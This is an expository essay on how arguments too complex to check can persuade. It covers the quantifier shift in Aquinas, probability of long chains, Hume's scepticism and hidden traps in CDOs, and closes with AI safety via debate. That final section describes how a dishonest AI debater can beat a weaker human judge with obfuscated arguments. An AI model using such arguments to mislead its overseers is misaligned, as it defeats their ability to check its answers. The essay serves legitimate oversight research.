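# How arguments too complex to check persuade people, and whether abstract reasoners are more vulnerable

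## What happens when an argument is too complex to check

People ordinarily accept an argument's conclusion because they have followed its steps and found them sound. When an argument is long, dense or abstract, they may run out of time, memory or knowledge partway through, miss a faulty step and still accept the conclusion. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and AI researchers have each studied part of this problem. Much of the interest is in whether people practised in abstract reasoning are persuaded by such arguments more or less often than others.

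A person's time, memory and knowledge limit how much of an argument they can verify. We call this limit their checking capacity.

### One invalid form, two subjects

Nobody falls for the argument that everyone has a mother, so one woman is everyone's mother. Logicians call the mistake a quantifier shift because it reverses the order of quantifiers, which are words such as "every" and "some". The premise is that every person has some mother, and the conclusion is that there is some woman who is every person's mother.

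The same shift is much harder to see in an argument about existence in general. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave five short arguments for the existence of God, and critics often charge the third, the Third Way, with a quantifier shift. In the English version printed in *Aquinas's Third Way* (Davies, 2001), Aquinas observes that some things come into being and perish, and so "need not be". He adds that any such thing at one time did not exist. Critics object to the next step, that "if everything need not be, once upon a time there was nothing." *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy*, an entry in Fallacy Files, an online catalogue of bad arguments, reduces this to the premise that everything fails to exist at some time and the conclusion that at some time everything fails to exist.

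In symbols, with ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is some" and ¬ for "not", the two arguments look like this:

- ∀x∃y Mother(y, x), therefore ∃y∀x Mother(y, x)
- ∀x∃t ¬Exists(x, t), therefore ∃t∀x ¬Exists(x, t)

On that reading they are the same inference, and a counterexample refutes it. A hotel can have three night porters who are each away from the desk at some hour, but never all at the same time.

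A reader can catch a mistake like this by checking whether each step follows from what came before (the step check) or whether the conclusion fits what the reader already knows (the conclusion check). A step whose premises do not support its conclusion is an unwarranted leap. *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning, explains the step check with school algebra. If x = y, then 2x = 2y always follows, but xy = xz does not always imply y = z. That inference gives a true result when x is 2 and y and z are both 3. With x = 0, y = 4 and z = 17, it turns the true statement 0 = 0 into 4 = 17, so the step is invalid whether or not anyone likes its result in a given case.

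Listeners reject the mother argument almost entirely by checking its conclusion. They know that no woman is everyone's mother, so they can tell that the argument has gone wrong before they look for the error, and they need no skill in logic to reject it.

Nobody has that sort of knowledge about whether there was ever a time with nothing in it, so the conclusion check has little to go on. The step check suffers too, for a less obvious reason. A natural way to test a step is to look for a case where the premise holds and the conclusion fails. With mothers, such cases come to mind unasked. With perishable things in general, the listener has to build one, as with the porters, and building one takes time and some idea of what to look for. Unfamiliar matter therefore weakens both checks at once. (Psychologists have compared familiar and unfamiliar content directly, in experiments on logical reasoning.)

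People who explain the quantifier shift fallacy nearly always move it to a familiar subject, where the audience can again check the conclusion against what they know. Feser (2011) points out that if every reader of his blog owns a computer, there need not be one computer that they all own. Davies notes that all roads lead somewhere, but they don't all lead to Rome. *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, a University of Arkansas handout, uses classes and teachers.

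Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas made the mistake. Harry Gensler accuses him of it in a logic textbook, along with Aristotle and Locke; Feser, who quotes the passage, thinks the charge is false of Aquinas. Davies reports that Anthony Kenny (1969) and John Wippel (2000) both found the Third Way logically flawed. Davies himself reads the step as the claim that nothing would exist if absolutely everything owed its existence to something else, which is a point about dependence and not really about time. John (2012), in *Aquinas and quantifier mistakes*, grants that Aquinas appears to shift the quantifiers, but argues that the reasoning becomes valid with the addition of a simple premise that any Aristotelian would have held. Fallacy Files calls the argument invalid and lists three extra premises that would partly repair it: the number of things is finite, nothing that perishes comes back,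 and nothing new appears. Even with these premises, the argument shows only that the universe will be empty at some time in the future, which does not help Aquinas.

Wording alone cannot show whether such an argument is valid. Feser (2011), in *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Oderberg: every material object has some colour, so there is some property, being coloured, that every material object has. This resembles the mother argument but is sound, because the conclusion does not pick out one particular colour. Davies similarly points out that the inference about roads is valid if "a place" can only mean Rome in the conversation. Checking the steps of an abstract argument therefore requires recognising bad forms and also understanding the subject well enough to tell which reading the author intended and which unstated premises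 the author was entitled to. A listener in a lecture hall has perhaps ten seconds to do this, while specialists who can spend years on one sentence of Aquinas still disagree about it.

### How a leap gets past the listener

Suppose that someone hears the Third Way read aloud once, and suppose that the critics are right about it.

The listener first has to interpret the opening phrase, "need not be." It sounds as if Aquinas meant things whose existence one can deny without contradiction, and Davies shows that the philosopher Ronald Hepburn read it that way. Davies argues that Aquinas meant things that nature generates and that can perish. The listener has to choose one sense and keep to it, while remembering that Aquinas supposes "everything is like this" only to refute it. This leaves the listener less capacity to check the doubtful step that comes later.

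The shift then takes only half a sentence, which reuses words the listener has just heard in a slightly different order. Someone following the gist will notice little change, because both versions are about things not existing at some time. Fallacy Files offers another reason people miss the shift, which is that the reverse inference is valid. If one person loves everybody, then everybody has someone who loves them. Since the valid and invalid inferences differ only in direction, a tired listener may recognise the pattern and accept the invalid one. This explanation is a guess, though a plausible one.

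Next, the conclusion should contradict something the listener knows, but in most abstract arguments it doesn't. The Third Way is different. Aquinas says that if there was once nothing, there would be nothing now, which is plainly false. But he is arguing by reduction to absurdity, so he wants an absurd result that he can blame on the supposition that everything is perishable. A listener who feels that something has gone wrong will take the feeling as a sign that the argument is working, and won't think to question the step from "everything is perishable" to "once there was nothing".

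The listener's attention may well recover after the leap, but that does little to help them catch it. The next step is that what does not exist can begin to exist only through something that already exists. Many people find this reasonable, and it connects properly with what came before. The listener's later checks therefore succeed, and they remember several good steps and no bad one. To go back, they would have to rebuild the whole sequence from the start. Everything later in the argument, up to the being that "everyone calls God", depends on the leap they didn't check.

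This sequence is a reconstruction from the structure of one argument. Only experiments can show whether real listeners lapse where it predicts.

A persuader can also make a conclusion harder to check against what the listener knows by hiding it. In the debating contests of ancient Greece, a questioner who wanted to win would hide the purpose of the premises he asked for. The answerer granted them one at a time, each harmless by itself, and could not compare the conclusion with what he knew until he had granted them all.

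Both checks can also reject true conclusions. Someone who relied only on the conclusion check would reject every true result that sounded strange. *Local Validity* argues in favour of the step check that once people trust the rules for single steps more than their reaction to whole conclusions, a proof can convince them of truths they would otherwise have rejected. But when the step check misses an error, the same trust stops the conclusion check from acting as a safeguard. Whether this trust leaves practised reasoners worse off on balance is an empirical question, since practice may also make them better at catching bad steps.

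### Noticed and unnoticed overload

Some listeners notice that they can't follow an argument. This noticed overload leaves them to judge the argument by something other than its steps. *The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, a 2020 LessWrong essay, describes how they do this. When a person can't understand a speaker, the speaker may know far more than the listener or may be talking nonsense. These can look the same to the listener, who therefore relies on source cues, which are signs of reliability outside the argument itself, such as the speaker's qualifications, social position, confidence and speed of reply. With written arguments, sophisticated language and complexity also serve as cues, so the same complexity that stops readers from checking an argument can give them a reason to believe it.

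The bluff goes unchallenged because people dislike admitting that they have not understood. The essay also cites politeness as a motive. Disagreeing with someone treats their view as a serious position, but telling them it makes no sense is an insult, and listeners who care about arguing in good faith may be the most reluctant to say it. If everyone in a room stays quiet, each person can mistake the others' silence for understanding. One person asking for a plain explanation may be enough to break this, because it shows the others that they can ask too.

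*Bewilder Your Opponent by Mere Bombast*, on Changing Minds, reproduces a stratagem of the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who recommended using impressive nonsense against an opponent who privately feels out of his depth and habitually pretends to understand things he does not. In a HuffPost article about deliberate obscurity, or *skotison* in Greek, the US senator Elizabeth Warren cheerfully tells the economist Janet Yellen that she is lost, instead of pretending to follow Yellen's argument.

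None of this measures how common the bluff is. The essay relies on its author's experience of academic philosophy and on impressions of theology and art criticism. More ordinary explanations fit many of the same situations. The speaker may be bad at explaining, or the two people may lack a shared vocabulary. HuffPost goes further, arguing that senior people should know how to make themselves clear, so when they confuse us they probably mean to. That inference seems hasty, because senior people also tend to work on the subjects that are hardest to explain.

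In unnoticed overload, the listener believes they have followed the argument but has missed a leap. The Third Way is a good candidate because its sentences are short and its words mostly ordinary. A listener can understand every sentence without having checked how each one follows from the last, and understanding the sentences feels much like checking the steps between them. Such a listener has no reason to ask a question or wonder about the speaker's credentials. They will say that the argument itself convinced them, and they may repeat it with a confidence that someone who had merely trusted an expert would not have.

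A listener who knows they are confused can ask for an example or withhold judgement, if they are willing to look foolish, but a listener who doesn't know they missed anything has no reason to do either. Both can happen in the same audience, or to the same person, who may miss a leap in the argument near the start of a lecture and realise they are lost only near the end.

### Related ways of misleading people

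An overlong argument can mislead even when all its premises are true, because the error is in the reasoning that connects them. Checking each premise against the facts, which would expose a plain lie, will not reveal that error.

Another way to mislead people is to get them to agree to a loosely worded statement and later hold them to a meaning they never had in mind. A tenant who agrees to pay "reasonable costs" may have understood the conversation perfectly well, but then the landlord bills them for costs they didn't expect. The quantifier shift is similar, since ordinary English, as Fallacy Files notes, often leaves it unclear which of "every" and "some" governs the other. But in a quantifier shift, the ambiguity misleads the listener during the argument itself, at a step they were supposed to be checking.

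A debater who piles up many weak arguments also exhausts the audience, and replying to forty bad points takes longer than making them. But each point is easy to check by itself, and refuting one doesn't affect the other thirty-nine. In a chain of dependent steps, a single failure is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported, though it is hard to find.

### Persuaders who believe their own arguments

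A persuader can do all of this unintentionally. Read's *Logic* (1914) distinguishes paralogisms from sophisms. A paralogism is unintentional bad reasoning, whether the person is thinking alone or addressing others. A sophism is an argument that someone presents to others as sound while knowing or suspecting that it isn't. If Aquinas made a mistake, nothing suggests that it was a sophism. Someone who builds a long argument has a limited capacity to check it, like everybody else, and wants it to work. Even the incomprehensibility bluff may often be sincere. According to the 2020 essay, people whose audience cannot follow them can conclude either that they are talking nonsense or that they are brilliant, and the second conclusion is much more pleasant.

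Long arguments can also fail when every step follows from the last. *Local Validity* gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made several careful arguments that the Earth was less than a hundred million years old. They all failed because nobody in his day knew about nuclear reactions. A listener who checked every step would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

Writers often have honest reasons for making an argument complex. Some results need many steps, and some distinctions need their own words. A technical term can save a specialist a paragraph of explanation, but an outsider still needs that explanation. The specialist, who learned the term years ago, may not notice.

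## Why a convincing long argument can be weak evidence

If an argument needs all twenty of its steps to hold, and each is 95% likely to hold regardless of whether the others do, the chance that they all hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A listener who examined any single step would rightly think it fairly safe, but the argument as a whole probably contains a mistake. The chance that every step so far holds drops below 50% at the fourteenth step. For all twenty to hold with 90% probability, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

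The same thing happens to mathematical proofs, which have fewer errors per step but more steps. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out that if one step in a thousand is wrong, a proof with more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to fail.

People tend to underrate this effect. In a 1974 passage reproduced on fs.blog, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people overestimate how likely several events are to happen together. He attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one event and adjust too little. By extrapolation, a listener who thinks each step of an argument is 95% likely to be correct would give the whole argument a probability much too close to 95%. But the studies he cites were about gambles and probability judgements, and people rarely state the odds on a step in an argument.

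### When the calculation misleads

The figure of 0.36 assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose half of all authors never make mistakes and the other half have a 10% chance of making one at each step. The average step is still 95% likely to hold, but a twenty-step argument by a randomly chosen author holds with probability 0.56, because the errors are concentrated in the careless authors' work. Dependence can also lower the probability that the whole argument holds. If an editor knows that a twenty-line proof contains exactly one mistake, equally likely to be in any line, then each line is 95% likely to be correct, but the proof is certainly wrong.

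The 0.36 is the probability that the argument holds, but the conclusion may be true for some other reason. If the conclusion has a 10% chance of being true when the argument fails, its total probability is 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.10), or about 0.42.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, objects to this way of estimating and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

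The 2% may have been a fair forecast at the time, but the 50% for the later stages looks wrong. Silver should have estimated it on the assumption that Trump had already won the first four, in which case Trump would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Forecasters know this in principle but still find it hard to adjust enough for a surprise they are only imagining. They may also list stages that turn out to be unnecessary, such as the convention fight that Trump avoided by collecting enough delegates. People asked for a probability also tend to choose one near the middle of the range, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

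Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method. Jeff Kaufman disagrees. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the odds of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), on his blog jefftk, Kaufman replies that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier stages going well. He adds that businesses commonly estimate how many prospects will become customers by working through the stages, and that this works better than guessing the total. But he admits that in his first attempt the "other" categories alone came to a 75% chance of failure.

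Kaufman has the better of this, because the multiplication itself is correct once the probabilities are conditional:

P(all steps hold) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The formula holds whether or not the steps are independent. If an argument needs every step, it can't be more reliable than its least reliable step, and each further doubtful step makes it less reliable. But Yudkowsky's objection does mean there is no reason to trust a particular number such as 0.36 unless someone has thought about how the steps depend on one another.

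The number of separate routes to the conclusion matters a good deal. If the same twenty steps form two separate arguments of ten steps, each sufficient on its own, the probability that at least one holds is 0.84. In 1785, Thomas Reid compared this kind of reasoning to a rope of many slender fibres, which can bear a load that no single fibre could. An advocate can also use many weak arguments to make a conclusion seem more likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes this error, which is the opposite of Silver's. If ten independent routes to a conclusion each have a 2% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 18%. If the advocate persuades the audience that each has a 5% chance, the combined figure rises to 40%.

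Viteri and DeDeo think mathematicians can be so confident in long proofs because the claims in them tend to have several lines of support. They mapped which claims depend on which in forty-eight proofs written for Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and in four works by human authors, including Euclid's geometry. Later claims often drew on earlier ones by several paths. They then modelled a fallible reader who starts out mildly inclined to believe the proof. This reader gains confidence in a claim both from the claims that support it and from plausible claims that follow from it, much as people use the step check and the conclusion check together. With an error rate of 1% per step, the model reader ended up more than 99% sure of most of the theorems, which could not happen if each claim depended only on the one before it.

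But this model describes how people become confident, and they can become confident of something false. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a flawed proof may have plenty of reasonable-looking consequences and lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". They had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. They also found that, in their model, confidence in the theorem can fall when the reader relies too heavily on consequences and too little on the steps. When an abstract argument is about something unfamiliar, the listener may have no independent idea of which consequences are plausible, and then the consequences provide little support.

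### What being convinced is worth

How much a convincing argument should change someone's mind depends on how often they would find it convincing if its claim were false.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are true, so a listener gives each one a 10% chance of being true before hearing any argument. For simplicity, assume every true claim comes with a sound argument and every false claim with an unsound one. The listener accepts 90% of the sound arguments, and so accepts 90 true claims. If the listener also rejects 90% of the 900 unsound arguments, the listener still accepts 90 false claims. Half of the accepted claims are true, so a convincing argument raises the listener's belief in a claim from 10% to 50%.

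If the arguments are so complex that the listener catches only 30% of the unsound ones, the listener is still convinced of the same 90 true claims, but also of 630 false ones. Only 90 of the 720 convincing arguments are for true claims, so belief rises to just 12.5%.

The odds that a claim is true after hearing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The odds here start at 1 to 9. For the listener who catches most bad arguments, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9, and the odds become even. For the overloaded listener, it is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, and the odds become 1 to 7. Both listeners may feel equally convinced, but bad arguments convince the overloaded listener more often, and listeners can't find out how often this happens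 to them by examining the argument that has just convinced them.

A persuader can get a similar result from a listener who checks well, simply by trying again. Suppose that the listener catches 90% of unsound arguments, but the persuader has ten independent versions. The chance that the listener catches all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.35, so at least one version gets through with probability 0.65. If a true claim still needs only its one sound argument, belief rises to about 13%. (Allowing ten sound versions for true claims as well brings it to just under 15%.)

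| Listener and persuader | True claims accepted, of 100 | False claims accepted, of 900 | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a convincing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of unsound arguments | 90 | 90 | 9 | 50% |
| Catches 30% | 90 | 630 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Catches 90%, but the persuader has ten tries | 90 | 586 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Catches 10% | 90 | 810 | 1 | 10% |

A listener who heard all ten versions would remember rejecting nine. More often, the persuader has tried the earlier versions on other people, and the listener hears only the one that worked. Real versions also aren't independent, because a persuader who hears an objection can rewrite the argument to avoid it. The flaw in the tenth version may well be harder to find than the flaw in the first.

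These figures also assume that complexity doesn't make sound arguments less convincing, which is generous. If the overloaded listener accepted only 60% of the sound arguments and 70% of the unsound ones, being convinced would be a reason to lower belief from 10% to about 9%. This could happen if people put more skill into defending doubtful claims than into explaining true ones. Descartes thought they did. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work from the 1620s, he complained that writers who carelessly adopt a disputed opinion defend it with their subtlest arguments, and that when they discover something certain they wrap it in complications. He suspected they feared that a plain explanation would make the discovery seem less important.

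### Rival theories that all convince

In the last row of the table, the listener accepts unsound arguments as often as sound ones, so being convinced gives them no reason to change their belief. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes something close to this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept switching sides for several more rounds.

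He got out of it by reading other pseudohistorians. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, all of them had seemingly overwhelming evidence, and their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and the giant waves from a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, he reasoned, then an argument's convincingness is no evidence either way and he should keep the view he had before. (Whether people should refuse to consider such arguments at all is a separate question.)

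Reading rival theories lets people estimate how often bad arguments convince them, even when they don't know the right answer. If four incompatible theories have each convinced someone, at least three of the arguments were unsound. Alexander's sample was unrepresentative, since he was reading some of the most persuasive writers in a notoriously misleading genre. He does not generalise very far from it, and says he still trusts his own reasoning in most other matters.

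Some readers of the 2013 version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* thought Alexander had given up too easily on judging arguments for himself. One wrote that a person with some scientific training can tell a study of 15 people from a study of 15,000, check an author's arithmetic and ask an expert. She had once looked through an 1880 book of herbal medicine and found out in thirty seconds online that most of the treatments were poisonous. Another had followed the dispute between creationists and biologists through many rounds of replies, and found that it became clear who was right. Alexander answered that creationism was a special case, because he began almost certain that it was false and because experts had taken the trouble to rebut it point by point.

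The readers are surely right that nobody's catch rate is fixed. Someone with a free week and a library could move from a lower row of the table to the top one. But people can also misjudge their own catch rate. A third reader mentioned acquaintances with science doctorates who sounded as self-aware and confident as the first reader, and who believed global warming was a hoax.

### Who is left to agree

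A listener who can't judge an argument might ask people who have studied it in depth. In his essay *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why this can mislead. He supposes that how compelling an argument seems to a person is its true strength plus some random error. People who find the first round of arguments weak lose interest and leave. The others raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and then some of them leave too.

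Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a case made in five rounds. In each round, 70% of the people who hear it accept it, and the rest leave. About 240 people reach the last round and 168 of them accept it, so 70% of the people who heard the whole case believe it. If all 1,000 had to hear all five rounds and judged each one separately, only 17% would accept everything.

The people who left also did so at different rounds, and 70% of those who heard any given round were satisfied with it. A believer can therefore truthfully tell any sceptic that most people who have considered their objection think it fails, even though sceptics outnumber believers by about five to one. A weak opening round may even help the later ones persuade, because the people most likely to find faults in them have already left.

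None of this is evidence against the claim. Most people who finish a course in quantum mechanics also accept the theory, after many others have dropped out, and they have learned something along the way. But people who finish a long argument would agree with it at much the same rate whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Knowing how many people started and why the others left would be more informative.

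### Descartes and Hume on checking long arguments

Descartes thought that long deductions were risky mainly because they rely on memory. In Rule VII he imagines learning how one magnitude, A, relates to B, then how B relates to C, C to D and D to E. He still doesn't see how A relates to E, and he can't work it out unless he remembers all four relations. Rule XI adds that when a conclusion is too complex to grasp at once, its certainty partly depends on memory, which is "perishable and weak". He recommends going through the chain repeatedly until he passes from the first link to the last so quickly that he seems to see the whole at once. He warns that people in a hurry make "unconsidered jumps".

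Rereading an argument is a good way to catch errors missed through inattention. If each reading independently catches 90% of the faulty steps, two readings catch 99%. Rereading is much less effective against misunderstandings. A reader who misses a quantifier shift because both versions seem to mean the same thing will probably miss it again for the same reason. By the tenth reading, the flawed argument will feel very smooth, just as a proof does to someone who has mastered it.

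Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), asked how far people should trust their own checking. The rules of mathematics may be infallible, he argued, but the people who apply them are not. They should therefore correct each judgement by their record of past successes and failures, allowing for how simple or intricate the question is. He observed that mathematicians behave this way in practice. They do not fully trust a new proof, and their confidence grows each time they go over it, grows more when their friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world applauds. (Trammell's argument suggests that the applause is worth less if everyone who disliked the proof has stopped reading.)

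Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, illustrates this with someone who solves a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. If they have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, insurance against a mistake is worth up to $50. So far this is the same reasoning as in the table, where how strongly being convinced counts as evidence depends on the listener's record with similar arguments.

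Hume then argued that the 95% estimate also comes from a fallible mind, so it needs its own check, which needs another, without end. He claimed that each new doubt weakens the original belief, even when the check comes out favourably, until nothing is left of it. He seems to have meant that the person ends up completely undecided, since losing all the evidence for a claim does not provide evidence against it.

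The standard reply is that a favourable check strengthens a belief. If the person with the equation goes back over their records and finds they were right 97% of the time, they should become more confident. Reid made this reply in the eighteenth century, and D. G. C. MacNabb revived it in the twentieth. Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, adds that an estimate of one's own error rate may be too pessimistic just as easily as too optimistic. Hume offers no reason to expect that corrections will always lower confidence.

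Millican suspects that Hume was thinking of something like a message passed along a line of people, each of whom may garble it. The more people it passes through, the less trustworthy it becomes. But another witness who reports having seen the same event usually makes the event more credible, even if that witness is only slightly reliable. The steps of an argument are like the messengers, because each depends on the one before. Checks on the argument are more like extra witnesses, as long as they don't all repeat the same mistake.

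Reid also noticed that endless doubts need not add up to total doubt. If the first takes away 5% of a belief, the second 2.5%, the third 1.25% and so on, about 90% of the belief survives however long the series continues. Robert Fogelin has replied on Hume's behalf that the doubts would not keep shrinking in this way. Millican finds that reply reasonable, but he objects that nobody has to start on the series. To judge how well they estimate their own accuracy, people would need a record of their past estimates, which hardly anyone has, and one level further up there is nothing to consult. Other scholars, such as Ted Morris, think that stopping after the first check is mere dogmatism. Owen's *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's verdict that Hume's argument was "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

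Hume did not believe his own conclusion and thought nobody could. He expected readers to find no error in the argument and to go on believing things as before. He thought this was because following such reasoning takes effort, and the effort weakens conviction. He wrote that an argument which would persuade people in history or politics has little influence on them in metaphysics, even when they understand it perfectly. If Hume is right, people already discount difficult arguments, including sound ones, and making an argument harder to follow makes it less persuasive.

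## Mathematical results on checkers with limited time

A flaw in an argument can be easy to plant even when finding it would take more computing time than anyone has. Rereading the argument won't reveal such a flaw, though it may reveal a faulty step that the reader missed through inattention.

Multiplication is the simplest example. Anyone with a pen can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 in a minute or two and get 39,888,977. Someone given only the product may have to try about 750 primes to find the factor 5,683. This difference in difficulty grows with the number of digits. A computer can still quickly multiply two 500-digit primes, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any plausible time. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, though most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

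Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describe a deliberately absurd financial contract that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The contract contains an enormous number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying knows the factors and can estimate what the contract is worth. Even a highly sophisticated bank could read the whole contract and still not know how much to pay for it.

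### Hiding bad loans in full view

Nobody trades contracts like that, so Arora and colleagues asked whether the same thing could happen with products people do trade. They started from the lemons problem in economics. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, but one used car in five is a worthless "lemon" and buyers can't tell which. A buyer will then pay at most $800. Owners who know that their cars work won't sell at that price, so only the lemons remain on the market.

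A bank selling mortgages has the same problem, because it knows more about the borrowers than the buyer does. One remedy is a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, which pools many loans and divides the income. If 100 mortgages each pay $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and the defaults are independent, the bank can sell the first $80 million of income and keep the rest. The buyer then loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If the default rate is 15% instead of 10%, the whole pool is worth $5 million less, but the buyer's share is worth only about $150,000 less, so the buyer hardly needs to know the true rate. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a single large CDO can almost eliminate the lemons problem in this way.

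But a bank that sells many CDOs at once also chooses which loans go into each one. In the model, loans come in classes, such as borrowers with similar credit scores in one region. Some classes are lemons, in which every loan defaults. Loans in the other classes default half the time. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyer knows only roughly how many are. In the simplest version, each CDO holds loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of them default.

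Suppose each CDO holds 100 loans and fails, paying nothing, if more than 65 default. Without lemons, a CDO fails about once in a thousand times. If the bank spreads thirty lemons over fifteen CDOs, two in each, each CDO's chance of failing is still below one in 500. If it puts all thirty in one CDO, that CDO fails nearly half the time. The bank therefore gains by concentrating its lemons in a few CDOs, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap.

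Each loan's class and CDO are public, so the buyer can draw a line from each class to every CDO that contains one of its loans. A booby trap is a group of classes and a group of CDOs with more lines between them than chance would produce.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could find the cluster by checking every possible set of classes, and could refuse to buy if any set was crowded into a few CDOs. The buyer wouldn't need to know which classes were lemons, because random pooling almost never produces such a cluster. But 200 classes contain more than 10^27 sets of 20, so no real buyer could check them all.

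A real buyer would need a shortcut, and the theorem assumes that none exists. In the full working paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) state this as the densest subgraph assumption, which is that, for certain sizes of network and cluster, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network from one in which somebody has planted a dense cluster. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This is a stronger assumption than the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. In 2010 Barak and two other computer scientists proposed a cryptographic system that relies partly on a similar assumption. Arora and colleagues chose nearly the strongest version consistent with known algorithms, and they acknowledge that better algorithms would reduce the losses a seller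 could hide.

Whether a hidden trap makes the lemons problem worse than it would be without derivatives depends on the CDO's design. With the all-or-nothing CDOs described above, a trap makes the lemons cost the buyer much more than they would if the buyer bought the loans directly, while honest pooling makes them cost much less. With ordinary CDOs, which lose value gradually as defaults mount, a buyer who falls into the trap does worse than with honest pooling but still better than with no CDO.

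Honest sellers also lose, because they have no simple way to prove that their CDOs contain no trap, and a sensible buyer who can't tell whether a CDO contains one will pay only what a CDO with a trap is worth. In some versions of the model, a buyer can't prove that the seller tampered with the pools even after losing the money. Arora and colleagues did find tamperproof designs for their simplest setting. The theorem can't show whether any bank has ever planted such a trap. Answering that would require records from real markets.

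### Debate before a weaker judge

A buyer who can't find the trap might ask a rival bank to look for it, since rivals have as much computing power as the seller and a strong incentive to expose a cheat. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar check on AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

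Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, which is one too many. The judge can't count them. But Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check that her counts add up in each round and test that one number for primality.

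In the notation of quantifiers, Alice wins a debate of two statements about a question q if

∃x∀y H(q, x, y)

Alice can win a debate of two statements if there is some statement x such that, whatever statement y Bob replies with, the judge H sides with her. Longer debates add more quantifiers, alternating between "there is some" and "for every". Irving and colleagues show that debate with perfect play lets an efficient judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge heard only one side, it could settle only questions in NP, where a "yes" answer comes with a proof short enough to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. The number of places to look grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring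 the size only doubles the number of places.

Both debaters in the 2018 theorem have unlimited computing power, so Bob can count the primes himself and always knows which half of the range contains the error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to match it.

### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had passed a short critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which exposed shifts in meaning.

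Even after all these changes, a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument that both debaters knew must contain a mistake, although neither could find it. This is called an obfuscated argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they had been studying.

Their example is factoring. A computer can quickly show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge and that nobody could factor in 2020. Both debaters know that it is composite. The dishonest one claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be well on the way to factoring the number.

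(The example needs a small repair. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the second claim should cover only the numbers from X up to the square root. Otherwise the honest debater could always tell which claim to attack first. For 39,888,977 the square root is about 6,316. If X is 3,000, the second claim is the false one, because of 5,683.)

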